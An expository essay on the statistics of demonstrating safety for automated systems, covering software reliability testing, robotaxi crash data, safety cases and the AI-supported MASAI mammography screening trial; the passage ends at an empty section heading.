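Engineers have looked for ways to shorten the time needed to demonstrate safety. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the main ones in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one failure per ten billion hours, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

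Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If software receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.3. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing saves little time. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini later accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the software's answers does so correctly.

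Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability-growth model. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. The first program failed on 98 percent of inputs after one fix and on 0.08 percent after six. If the trend continued, its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear. For the other programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

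Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each fix removes less of the danger than the last, and the next bug takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it had not.

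The most promising idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours, yet no version would need more than a few weeks of testing.

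This result depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the three versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle correctly. Suppose versions fail on one input in a thousand on average, but all the failures fall within the hardest 1 percent of inputs, where each version fails a tenth of the time. Two versions will then fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

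Testers cannot measure the rate of joint failures by waiting for them, because these failures are as rare as the accidents the testers hoped to avoid waiting for. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would probably include none. Backup versions still improve reliability. Daniels and Tudor (2022) report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that a later analysis of the Knight and Leveson data found three voting versions to be five to nine times as reliable as one. If the versions had failed independently at the experiment's average rate, three would have been nearly 500 times as reliable as one.

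### Predicting from a clean record

An authority needs to know what will happen after it approves a system, and a clean record is weaker evidence about that than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. They imagined an observer with no earlier opinion about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

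*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. The observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure before the program had an even chance of completing a billion more.

Observers usually have some evidence before testing begins. In the simplest version of the model, this evidence counts as *b* extra hours of operation without failure, so a program that passes a test of *t*₀ hours has an even chance of lasting another *b* + *t*₀ hours. If an authority wants an even chance of a million hours but can test for only 1,000, it must start with evidence worth 999,000 hours. The test then supplies a thousandth of the total, and nearly all the confidence comes from what the authority believed beforehand.

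A developer's good reputation does not easily fill this gap. If a development method has produced *n* successful systems and no failures, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. It is also often unclear whether the new system is similar enough to the old ones for their success to count as evidence.

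### How much earlier evidence can help

In such calculations, a starting belief chosen for mathematical convenience may be more optimistic than anyone can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, address this by requiring only three inputs from the assessor: the accident rate ε that the developers were trying to reach, the assessor's confidence θ that they reached it, and a lower limit on the accident rate that any real vehicle could achieve. The method then uses the starting belief least favorable to the car among all those that fit these inputs.

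For a run with no deaths, the worst case is that a car that missed the target is only just more dangerous than the regulator allows, because such a car is the hardest to expose by driving it. If *p* is the death rate the regulator allows and *c* the confidence it wants, the miles needed are approximately

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − θ)/((1 − *c*)θ)]/(*p* − ε).

Suppose the regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the cars match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developers are aiming for one-hundredth of that rate.

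| Confidence before road testing that the cars met the target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who begins with even odds needs almost exactly the classical 275 million miles. One who is already 90 percent confident needs a quarter of that, and a skeptic needs much more.

A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. Zhao and colleagues suggest a floor of one death per thousand trillion miles for the car's death rate. With that floor and 90 percent starting confidence, the requirement rises from 69 million miles with no deaths to about 1.6 billion with one. This is because the assessor had allowed that a car meeting the target might be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car being tested is not almost perfect.

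Earlier evidence can therefore reduce the testing a proponent needs, but the two sides will argue about θ. If a supplier reports 90 percent confidence and a union 10 percent, the required testing differs by 400 million miles. The supplier should have to support its number with evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car when something goes wrong. Engineers can verify such a subsystem more thoroughly than the software that learns to drive, and they could then look up how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

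### Objections to counting hours at all

Daniels and Tudor, who work in the safety software industry, reject the assumption that software has a constant chance of failing. A program that mishandles leap years could start on March 1, 2016, run without failing for 35,040 hours and then fail on February 29, 2020. A program that counts its own executions might work 65,535 times and fail on the next. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is the same as running one copy for a million hours, because some faults appear only after a program has run for a long time.

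These are good reasons to distrust a clean record, but they do not make the proponent's task easier. If failures cluster in circumstances the test never reached, a test of length 3/λ is too short. Lorenzo Strigini made a similar point in the exchange with Jones. He granted that it is normally wrong to assume that a system does not change, but thought it useful to check whether a claim would hold even under the best possible conditions.

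Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that some engineers took their argument to mean that nobody should demand failure probabilities for software. Others used it to defend aviation's practice of certifying software by how carefully its developers worked, without proof that the software meets the required failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe that it leads to fewer accidents, which is itself a claim about probability. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system. A few lines of code that shut down a reactor, for example, are easier to assess than a national air traffic control network.

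Operating records can also omit what kinds of mistakes occurred. Suppose a monitor decides 50,000 times whether a car should brake, and its log shows only that it made four mistakes. Those could be needless stops or missed pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that an assessor who has only the total number of mistakes can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use it cautiously. It is therefore reasonable for an opponent to demand detailed logs.

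### The null hypothesis assigns the burden

A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis, the claim that the tester keeps unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Kalra and Paddock's null hypothesis was that automated cars are no safer than human drivers. Butler and Finelli described a test in their appendix with the opposite null hypothesis, that the system is as reliable as required.

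Suppose the authority runs the software on a hundred desks for a year and has no accident. Software with the controllers' accident rate would have a 92 percent chance of an accident-free year, so a tester cannot reject the null hypothesis that the software is more dangerous, and has no reason to reject the null hypothesis that it is as safe. The supplier loses if the tester starts from the first hypothesis and wins if the tester starts from the second, so choosing the null hypothesis assigns the burden of persuasion.

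The choice of null hypothesis also determines which error the usual 5 percent limit applies to. With Kalra and Paddock's, the limit applies to the chance of approving a car that is no better than human drivers, while with Butler and Finelli's it would apply to the chance of rejecting a good system, which engineers call the producer's risk. A supplier who reports a test "at the 95 percent level" should say which error was limited to 5 percent.

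The burden also depends on what the proponent has to show. Suppose human drivers would have had 400 injury crashes over some distance, and automated cars have 390. The proponent can be 95 percent confident that the automated cars' true average over that distance is below about 424, and equally confident that it is above about 358.

| What someone must prove | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cars are safer (superiority) | Upper limit below 400 | Not proved |
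| The cars are at least as safe (equivalence) | Upper limit no higher than 400 | Not proved |
| The cars are at most 5 percent worse (non-inferiority) | Upper limit no higher than 420 | Not proved |
| The cars are at most 10 percent worse (non-inferiority) | Upper limit no higher than 440 | Proved |
| The cars are more dangerous | Lower limit above 400 | Not proved |

The cars had fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, but they fail the first three tests. They pass only if the regulator sets a non-inferiority margin of 10 percent, which means deciding in advance to treat performance up to 10 percent worse than that of human drivers as no worse. If opponents had to prove the cars dangerous instead, the cars would stay on the road.

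The first two rows give the same answer, and with accident counts they practically always will. The wording of the requirement mattered in the BNSF track dispute, but a tester who allows no margin must push the upper limit down to the human rate under either wording. A regulator that asks only for equivalence, and wants statistical proof of it, has in effect asked for an improvement unless it also sets a margin. (Statisticians often use "equivalence" for a two-sided test that a system is neither much worse nor much better. These cars would narrowly fail such a test with a 10 percent margin because they might be more than 10 percent safer, which no safety regulator should hold against them.)

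A margin shortens the test considerably. Kalra and Paddock mention non-inferiority as an option when people expect the cars to be better than human drivers but would accept slightly worse. If the cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths, a 10 percent margin reduces the required distance from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion. If they are exactly as safe as human drivers, the required distance with that margin is about 57 billion miles. Without a margin, no distance would give them a good chance of passing.

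Allowing a margin means the regulator may approve a system that is worse than the one it replaces. If automated cars took over all American driving and were 10 percent deadlier, about 3,700 more people would die each year at the 2016 level of road deaths. Margins can also add up if the regulator compares each new system with the one it replaces. Five approvals in a row, each 10 percent worse, would leave accidents 61 percent above the original level. The regulator can prevent this by always comparing new systems with the original human baseline, or with a better one. It should also fix the margin before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone who knew that the upper limit was 424 could choose a margin of 10 percent or 5 percent to get the answer they wanted.

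### Where the robotaxi evidence stands in 2026

Robotaxis are the best test so far of whether a developer can meet these requirements. By the end of 2015, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes. Analysts who compared the fleet with human drivers could not draw any conclusions about injuries or deaths. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven more than 220 million miles without a driver.

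That is more than the 161 million miles Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to prove a 20 percent reduction in injuries. Waymo claims a much larger reduction, 94 percent, in crashes causing serious injury or death. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of crash reports. According to Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the study compared 25.3 million driverless miles with 500,000 claims from more than 200 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury.

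Reason Foundation, a think tank that favors light regulation, gives these percentages without margins of error, which can be wide when robotaxis have so few claims. Suppose that human drivers would have had 25 injury claims over the same distance, and the robotaxis had 2. The reduction is 92 percent, but allowing for chance alone, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 99 percent, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

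That margin does not account for error in the human baseline, but a reduction this large could remain even if the error were big. If the comparison drivers had twice as many injury claims as people who drive where Waymo does, the true reduction would be 84 percent instead of 92. The baseline would have to be more than twelve times too high to erase the benefit. Critics such as Zipper are right that the comparison is not settled, and Waymo was involved in both studies. Still, for injuries, an opponent now has to identify an error large enough to matter, not just point out that the baseline is imperfect. The evidence covers only Waymo's cars, so another company cannot use it to meet its own burden of proof.

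A lower death rate is harder to show. At the current American average of one death per 74 million miles, the rule of three requires about 222 million miles without a death, almost exactly what Waymo has driven. One death would raise that to about 350 million miles, and two to about 470 million. Analysts would also have to agree on which deaths to count. If human drivers on the same city streets have only half as many deaths per mile as the national average, all of these distances double. Nobody can yet show from deaths alone, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that robotaxis are less deadly than human drivers on comparable roads.

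Some people think the evidence is already strong enough to act on. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares robotaxis to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working too well to withhold. It also quotes an author who says that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. The second comparison is weak as it stands, because doctors running a trial compare deaths among treated and untreated patients and don't halt it merely because some treated patients die. The first leaves out that doctors normally assign patients to each group at random and write the stopping rule in advance, whereas a robotaxi company chooses its own streets and decides when to publish. Doctors set the rule in advance because someone who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first good one will often find a benefit that isn't there.

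### New software and new cities

All these calculations treat 220 million miles as the record of one system, but the software has changed since the first million. Suppose Waymo had used ten versions for equal distances. The latest would have driven 22 million miles. If only those miles counted, a record with no deaths would rule out only death rates above one per 7.3 million miles, which is about ten times the human rate. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless the developer can justify keeping the old data.

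If an update changed only how the car parks, discarding all the miles driven before it would be too strict. But the developer should have to explain why a change could not have affected safety. Earlier versions also provide evidence of how often the developer's updates go wrong. After fifty good updates in a row, the formula for a successful method gives about a 2 percent chance that the next will be bad.

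Mathematicians have begun to calculate how much evidence from before a change to the system should count. Zhao and colleagues treat the accident rates before and after the change as unknown, and let the assessor state what they know about how the two are related. If the assessor is sure that the new version is no worse, the old record supports it fully. The less sure the assessor is, the more new miles the developer needs. Salako and Muhammad describe later work that extends this approach to evolving vehicles, including cases with little evidence from after the change.

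The same problem arises when a car moves to a new city, even if its code hasn't changed. Two hundred million miles in warm, dry cities are hardly any evidence about driving on ice. Zhao and colleagues show how to take account of a move to a "less stressful" environment, since a record from difficult roads should also hold on easier ones. But it is hard to know which roads are easier. Littlewood and Strigini observed that no one knew how to measure how stressful an environment is for software, and a road that is easy for people may confuse a machine. Engineers reused software from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, where a different flight path was enough to make the software fail and destroy the rocket.

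A developer can limit the danger by releasing each change to a few cars first. Salako and Muhammad cite a method by Peter Bishop and colleagues that calculates, from the accident-free miles so far, how many more a fleet can drive before the risk of an accident becomes too high. The permitted fleet grows as accident-free miles accumulate. If there is a 1 percent chance that a new version is ten times as deadly as human drivers, and otherwise it is almost perfect, about 17 million miles without a death would reduce that chance to 0.1 percent. A thousand cars driving 200 miles a day would need 85 days to drive that far, so a developer that updates its software every month would replace each version before finishing the test.

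## What counts as evidence when accidents are too rare to count?

An authority that expects one accident in eleven years needs evidence it can gather sooner. It can count near misses, run simulations, ask engineers to list hazards, check that the supplier followed standards, or run the software alongside the controllers without anyone acting on its output. None of these measures the accident rate directly, so the two sides have to argue about how much they can infer about it from each one.

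### Counting something more common

A surrogate measure is a more frequent event, such as a near miss or a track defect, counted in place of accidents. Suppose controllers let two vehicles come closer than the minimum distance once in 10,000 hours, and one in a thousand of these events leads to a collision. A hundred desks staffed around the clock would have about 88 such events a year, so a year with the software would be enough to show whether it had halved them.

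The accident rate is the near-miss rate multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes an accident, and automation can change both. A controller who sees two vehicles converging can shout a warning to the drivers, but software that has lost track of one vehicle can't warn its driver. If the software has half as many near misses, but one in a hundred ends in a collision instead of one in a thousand, accidents rise fivefold. Near misses are therefore a good guide to accident risk when the software affects only how often trouble starts and the same brakes and drivers still deal with it afterward.

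Surrogate measures have misled in breast screening. The cancers that screening finds are easy to count, but the number of interval cancers is a better test. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues give two examples of misleading surrogates in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. An older kind of computer-aided detection came with a 34 percent rise in the detection of in situ cancers, some of which would never cause harm, but no rise in the detection of invasive ones. Tomosynthesis, a more elaborate X-ray technique, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

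A surrogate measure such as near misses can still warn of danger. If near misses double, the authority has a good reason to stop, even though a fall in near misses would not prove the software safe. The authority also has to count near misses the same way for software and controllers. If the software logs every near miss automatically while controllers report their own, the software will look worse than it is.

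### Simulations and recordings

The supplier can simulate a thousand foggy mornings without hurting anyone. This is a good way to find faults, because one realistic failure in fog refutes the claim that the software copes with fog. Successes are evidence only about the situations the programmers included. Suppose those situations account for 90 percent of present accidents and the software prevents all of those accidents. If it is twenty times as likely as the controllers to have an accident in the remaining situations, total accidents will still double.

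Recordings contain events that no programmer would have invented. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers, and two radiologists judged whether it had marked the right place. Testing on recordings works well here because a mammogram stays the same whatever the reader decides, whereas traffic changes in response to what a vehicle does. If the software would have sent a vehicle left instead of right, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened, and the supplier again needs a simulator to work that out.

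### Hazard lists and standards

In a hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious it is, and add safeguards. The analysis can show that someone has dealt with every hazard on the list, but not that the list is complete. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that stopped in large numbers after a concert overloaded the mobile phone network, on a street not used for the concert. Stopping is a sensible safeguard when one car cannot proceed safely, but many cars stopped on the same street can delay a fire engine.

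Small risks also add up. Koopman and Widen note that carmakers usually reduce the risk of each hazard separately, and that ISO 26262, an international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, does not explicitly require them to calculate the total. If the control-room software had 200 hazards that each looked negligible, causing one accident per billion hours, it would have an accident every five million hours on average, which is twice the controllers' rate.

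Compliance with a standard shows that a developer followed practices that other engineers thought worthwhile. How much this proves depends on what the standard covers. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a car that works as its designers intended can comply and still be dangerous. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by incomplete requirements and the limits of sensors. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, covers the vehicle as a whole but leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

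Many standards also rely on an operator. Engineers show that a system is safe under stated conditions, and a person decides when those conditions no longer hold, as a pilot does when avoiding extreme weather. Without that person, the software must make that judgment itself and respond safely. A certificate that assumed an operator's judgment is weak evidence that the system is safe without an operator.

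### Running silently beside the controller

The supplier can feed its software the same live data that the human controller receives and record what the software would have done. This tests the software on real fog, real drivers and events that nobody thought to simulate. The authority can then list every disagreement and ask experts to judge which decision was right, preferably without telling them which was the software's.

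In a similar study in medicine, *ScreenTrustCAD*, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an AI system read mammograms alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. If its score exceeded a preset limit, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because the readings were independent, such a study can show both what the AI adds and what it misses.

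Silent running is less informative in a control room, because the controller's decisions shape the situations the software is tested on. A controller who spaces vehicles generously at eight o'clock may prevent a jam that the software would have caused by nine. Silent running therefore doesn't test how the software handles the consequences of its own decisions.

### The problem of removal

The authority could let the software direct traffic while a controller supervises. The software would then face those consequences, but the controller's saves would hide its failures. Let *f* be the rate at which the software makes errors that would end in an accident if nobody stepped in, and *c* the share that the controller catches. The accident rate is

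*f*(1 − *c*) with the controller, and *f* without.

If software has one accident per ten million hours under supervision, and controllers catch 99 percent of its dangerous errors, it would have one accident per 100,000 hours without them. If the authority approved unsupervised use based on the supervised record, the accident rate would be a hundred times higher than that record shows.

Counting interventions gives a better estimate of *f*, but some interventions are unnecessary and some help goes uncounted. A controller who phones a depot to keep a truck with bad brakes off the route prevents trouble without correcting the software. Supervision can also change over time. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show AI to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. If controllers did the same, *c* would fall and accidents would rise even though the software was no worse.

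Regulators face this problem with inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants wanted simulations as well as physical tests, and guarantees that human operators could intervene when needed. They also said that the safety argument for an autonomous robot must account for the absence of human oversight. A group discussing railway robots mentioned trespassers, whom human-operated systems can often manage better. Proof that an operator can intervene doesn't help a supplier who wants to remove the operator.

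### Letting the software work alone, a little at a time

Nobody can observe the effects of removing a controller while the controller is still at the desk, so at some point the authority has to let the software work alone. It can limit the harm by doing this in stages. Each stage needs a small exposure, a stopping rule fixed in advance and a way to restore the previous arrangement, such as the automatic return to more inspections in the 2025 track waiver.

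Suppose earlier tests have convinced the authority that the software is very unlikely to have more than one accident per 100,000 hours. If the software then runs one desk alone for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the chance of an accident is at most about 1 percent. The authority also needs to track something more common than accidents, such as vehicles passing within twice the minimum distance. Suppose this happens about ten times in 1,000 hours under the controllers. If the authority stops the trial at the sixteenth time, it has about a 5 percent chance of stopping software that is no worse than the controllers by this measure, and about an 84 percent chance of stopping software that is twice as bad.

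It should set the limit of sixteen passes before the trial. Otherwise, the supplier can dismiss the sixteenth as a driver's mistake, and the union can argue that twelve are already too many.

An authority can allow such a trial with less confidence in the software than permanent approval requires. Before approving the software permanently, it must believe that there will be no more than one accident per ten million hours. For six weeks at one desk, it can accept one per 100,000 hours, and it can look for evidence of that in tests that put no passenger at risk. This answers the objection that the trial is circular because the authority must already believe the software is safe, which the trial was supposed to establish.

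The objection still has some force. In the worst case, people on that route would face a hundred times their usual risk for six weeks, mostly for the benefit of later passengers. A 1 percent chance of a collision between two trucks may be tolerable, but a 1 percent chance of losing an airliner is not. Permission for one stage also can't count as permission for the next, because a supplier who treats it that way is assuming what the trial was meant to prove.

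### A short safety case

The authority needs a reason to believe the figure of one accident per 100,000 hours before the first stage begins. The supplier can provide one in a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, built from claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. A claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so whoever writes the case divides it into narrower claims that evidence can support or refute.

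The supplier's main claim might be that its software can run one desk alone for 1,000 hours, on a specified route and in specified weather, with at most a 1 percent chance of an accident. It would argue that the software will rarely give a dangerous instruction, that a separate monitor will stop the vehicles if it does, and that people can take over if conditions change.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt left |
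|---|---|---|
| The software gives at most one dangerous instruction per 3,200 hours | Two in 20,000 hours of silent running | Vehicles were following the controller, so the software never faced the results of its own instructions |
| The monitor misses at most 0.3 percent of them | It caught all 1,000 errors that engineers introduced on purpose | Real errors may be harder to catch, and the monitor uses the same cameras as the software |
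| The software stops traffic when the weather exceeds its limits | Tests in fog and with covered cameras | Smoke, or some other condition that nobody listed, may confuse it |
| A standby controller can take over within two minutes | Fifty successful drills | The controllers knew that a drill was coming |

The first two limits are the highest rates consistent with the evidence at the usual 95 percent confidence. Multiplying them gives about one accident per million hours, a tenth of the rate the trial allows. The monitor could therefore be somewhat less reliable than estimated, but if it missed more than about 3 percent of real errors, the resulting accidents alone would exceed the allowed rate. A dirty camera that blinded both the software and the monitor could easily cause that many misses. The supplier should give the monitor its own cameras, or run more tests in which both lose sight of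 the same vehicle.

The argument also needs what Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim, which justifies the step from the parts to the whole. Here, the side claim is that the table covers every important way an accident could happen. This is probably the hardest claim to support. For example, the table doesn't include an intruder sending false instructions to the vehicles.

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a logged case of the monitor missing an error. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't show it to be false, such as the shared cameras. Either kind meets the union's burden of production, so the supplier can't dismiss the point about the cameras merely because the union has no example of a failure.

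### Do authors only look for support?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She has criticized the method for encouraging confirmation bias, since someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may notice only the evidence that supports that conclusion.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006, leaking fuel met a hot pipe on one over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. The manufacturers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, which took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the danger. According to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

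In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the Nimrod inquiry, recalled that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in its safety case, and that few of them knew it existed. Forty percent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed off the safety case during a slide presentation. He called such documents "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be. He recommended renaming them "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

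Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. Defenders of safety cases reply to Leveson that the remedy for a one-sided argument is a challenge from someone else. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) says that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases but find the one about confirmation bias credible. They also point out that, for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work, so critics cannot assume that the alternatives are better.

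Independent challenge is a good way to counter confirmation bias in a safety case if the challenger is really independent. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, for authors to keep the bias out, so asking them to be more self-critical is unlikely to be enough. A regulator may not provide the challenge. According to a participant in the 2014 mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson has suggested that regulators who read a safety case tend to adopt its author's way of thinking. Another participant, Peter Ladkin, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not then suffer from the same bias.

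In the control-room dispute, the union has a strong reason to look for what the supplier missed, and its members know the work. But the union is also biased, so it should have to support its objections. The authority could pay for outside experts whom both sides accept, give them the full test records, and refuse approval until the supplier had answered the experts.

### A controlled trial in breast screening

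The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested replacing part of a human safety check with AI among more than 100,000 people in Sweden. Two radiologists there normally read each screening mammogram, because one may miss a cancer that the other sees. In one group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, but only one read the rest, which made up 92 percent of the first 40,000. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

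The image-storage software randomly assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, and neither she nor the person taking the images knew which one. The radiologists did know, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Randomization left only chance differences between the groups, including in age, clinic and machine. Unlike analysts of robotaxis, the researchers therefore did not need to adjust a human baseline.

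The researchers could also stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual rate of about 5. They planned to check this after enrolling 80,000 women. The trial still carried a risk, because at a rate of 3, screening would by then have missed about 80 cancers that it would normally have found. As an earlier warning, the researchers watched the share of women called back for more tests, because a drop could mean that radiologists were missing cancers. When the AI could not score an examination, radiologists read it in the usual way.

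At that check, Lång and colleagues found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. Radiologists in the AI group had done 44 percent fewer readings. But detection was only a surrogate measure, so the researchers waited another two years to count the interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening met the 20 percent non-inferiority margin the researchers had set in advance, because the upper limit did not exceed 1.20.

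The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It found a 12 percent reduction, but the data are also compatible with an 18 percent increase, or about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement. The researchers chose their margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload, and a health service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably have chosen a smaller one.

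Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. The difference was statistically significant, but it depends largely on the surrogate, cancers found at screening. The percentage is the number of those cancers divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, over the whole trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If detection had stayed at 5.0, the fall in interval cancers alone would have raised the percentage only to about 76. The rest of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and it overstates the benefit if some of those extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

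The trial supports replacing the second radiologist for most mammograms, but it did not test replacing both. Among the first 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, screening still found six cancers. A hospital that let the AI clear such examinations alone would save a lot of work but might miss cancers like those six. Finding out how many of these became interval cancers would require another trial.

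The results also come from one version of one AI system, at one reading center. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version, 1.7, with the newer 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given the top score was about the same, at 44.5 percent for version 2.1 and 45.0 percent for version 1.7. The MASAI researchers kept the trial's mammograms so that they could test later versions on them. These tests will show which images a new version scores differently, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

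### Why aviation can seldom do the same

Interval cancers are rare for any one woman, but the group without AI had about 93, which is enough to count. To expect 93 accidents at the controllers' rate, the transport authority would have to run its hundred desks for more than a thousand years, and then as many years again with the software. Aviation accidents are similarly scarce.

A mistake in reading one woman's mammogram also doesn't endanger the next woman. Aircraft share airspace, so an air traffic service could not safely assign each one at random to software or a controller. It would have to assign whole regions or days, which would leave far fewer units to compare. A missed cancer can do grave harm, but the woman may notice a lump, and she will normally have another mammogram within two years. Pilots and controllers may have only seconds to correct a mistake that could kill hundreds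 of people.

How well humans already do the job matters too. Two radiologists missed about a quarter of the cancers, so women in the trial could expect some benefit from AI, while airline passengers have little to gain from automation. The Swedish researchers told women about the trial in their screening invitations and let them opt out, and only 127 of the first 80,160 did. An airline could tell its passengers about an experiment, but it could not ask everyone living under the flight path for consent.

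Aviation authorities can still randomize smaller changes. An air traffic service could have its controllers use a new collision alert on randomly chosen days, then count how often aircraft come too close. That would be a good test of the alert, but it wouldn't show whether automation could replace the controllers, because they would be working on every day of the trial.

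## What would show that automation cannot match the human record

Aviation accidents are too rare to settle most disputes about replacing air traffic controllers. Some opponents of automation think they don't need accident statistics because a general argument shows that machines must do worse. Five such arguments are common and, if sound, they would prove different things.

| Argument | What it would prove if it were sound |
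|---|---|
| No specification can foresee every situation | Every automated system will sometimes fail |
| People improvise where machines cannot | Automation will lose some saves |
| People left to supervise lose the skill to step in | Automation with a human backup will be less safe than its designers expect |
| Past attempts failed | Those projects were flawed, and new promises deserve less trust |
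| Nobody can verify the required reliability | Nobody can know in advance whether the system is safe |

None of these conclusions means that every automated system would have more accidents than the people it replaced. An opponent of automation can get closer to that claim by adding numbers, such as how often unforeseen situations arise and how much better people handle them, but the argument then depends on those numbers.

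### Situations that nobody foresaw

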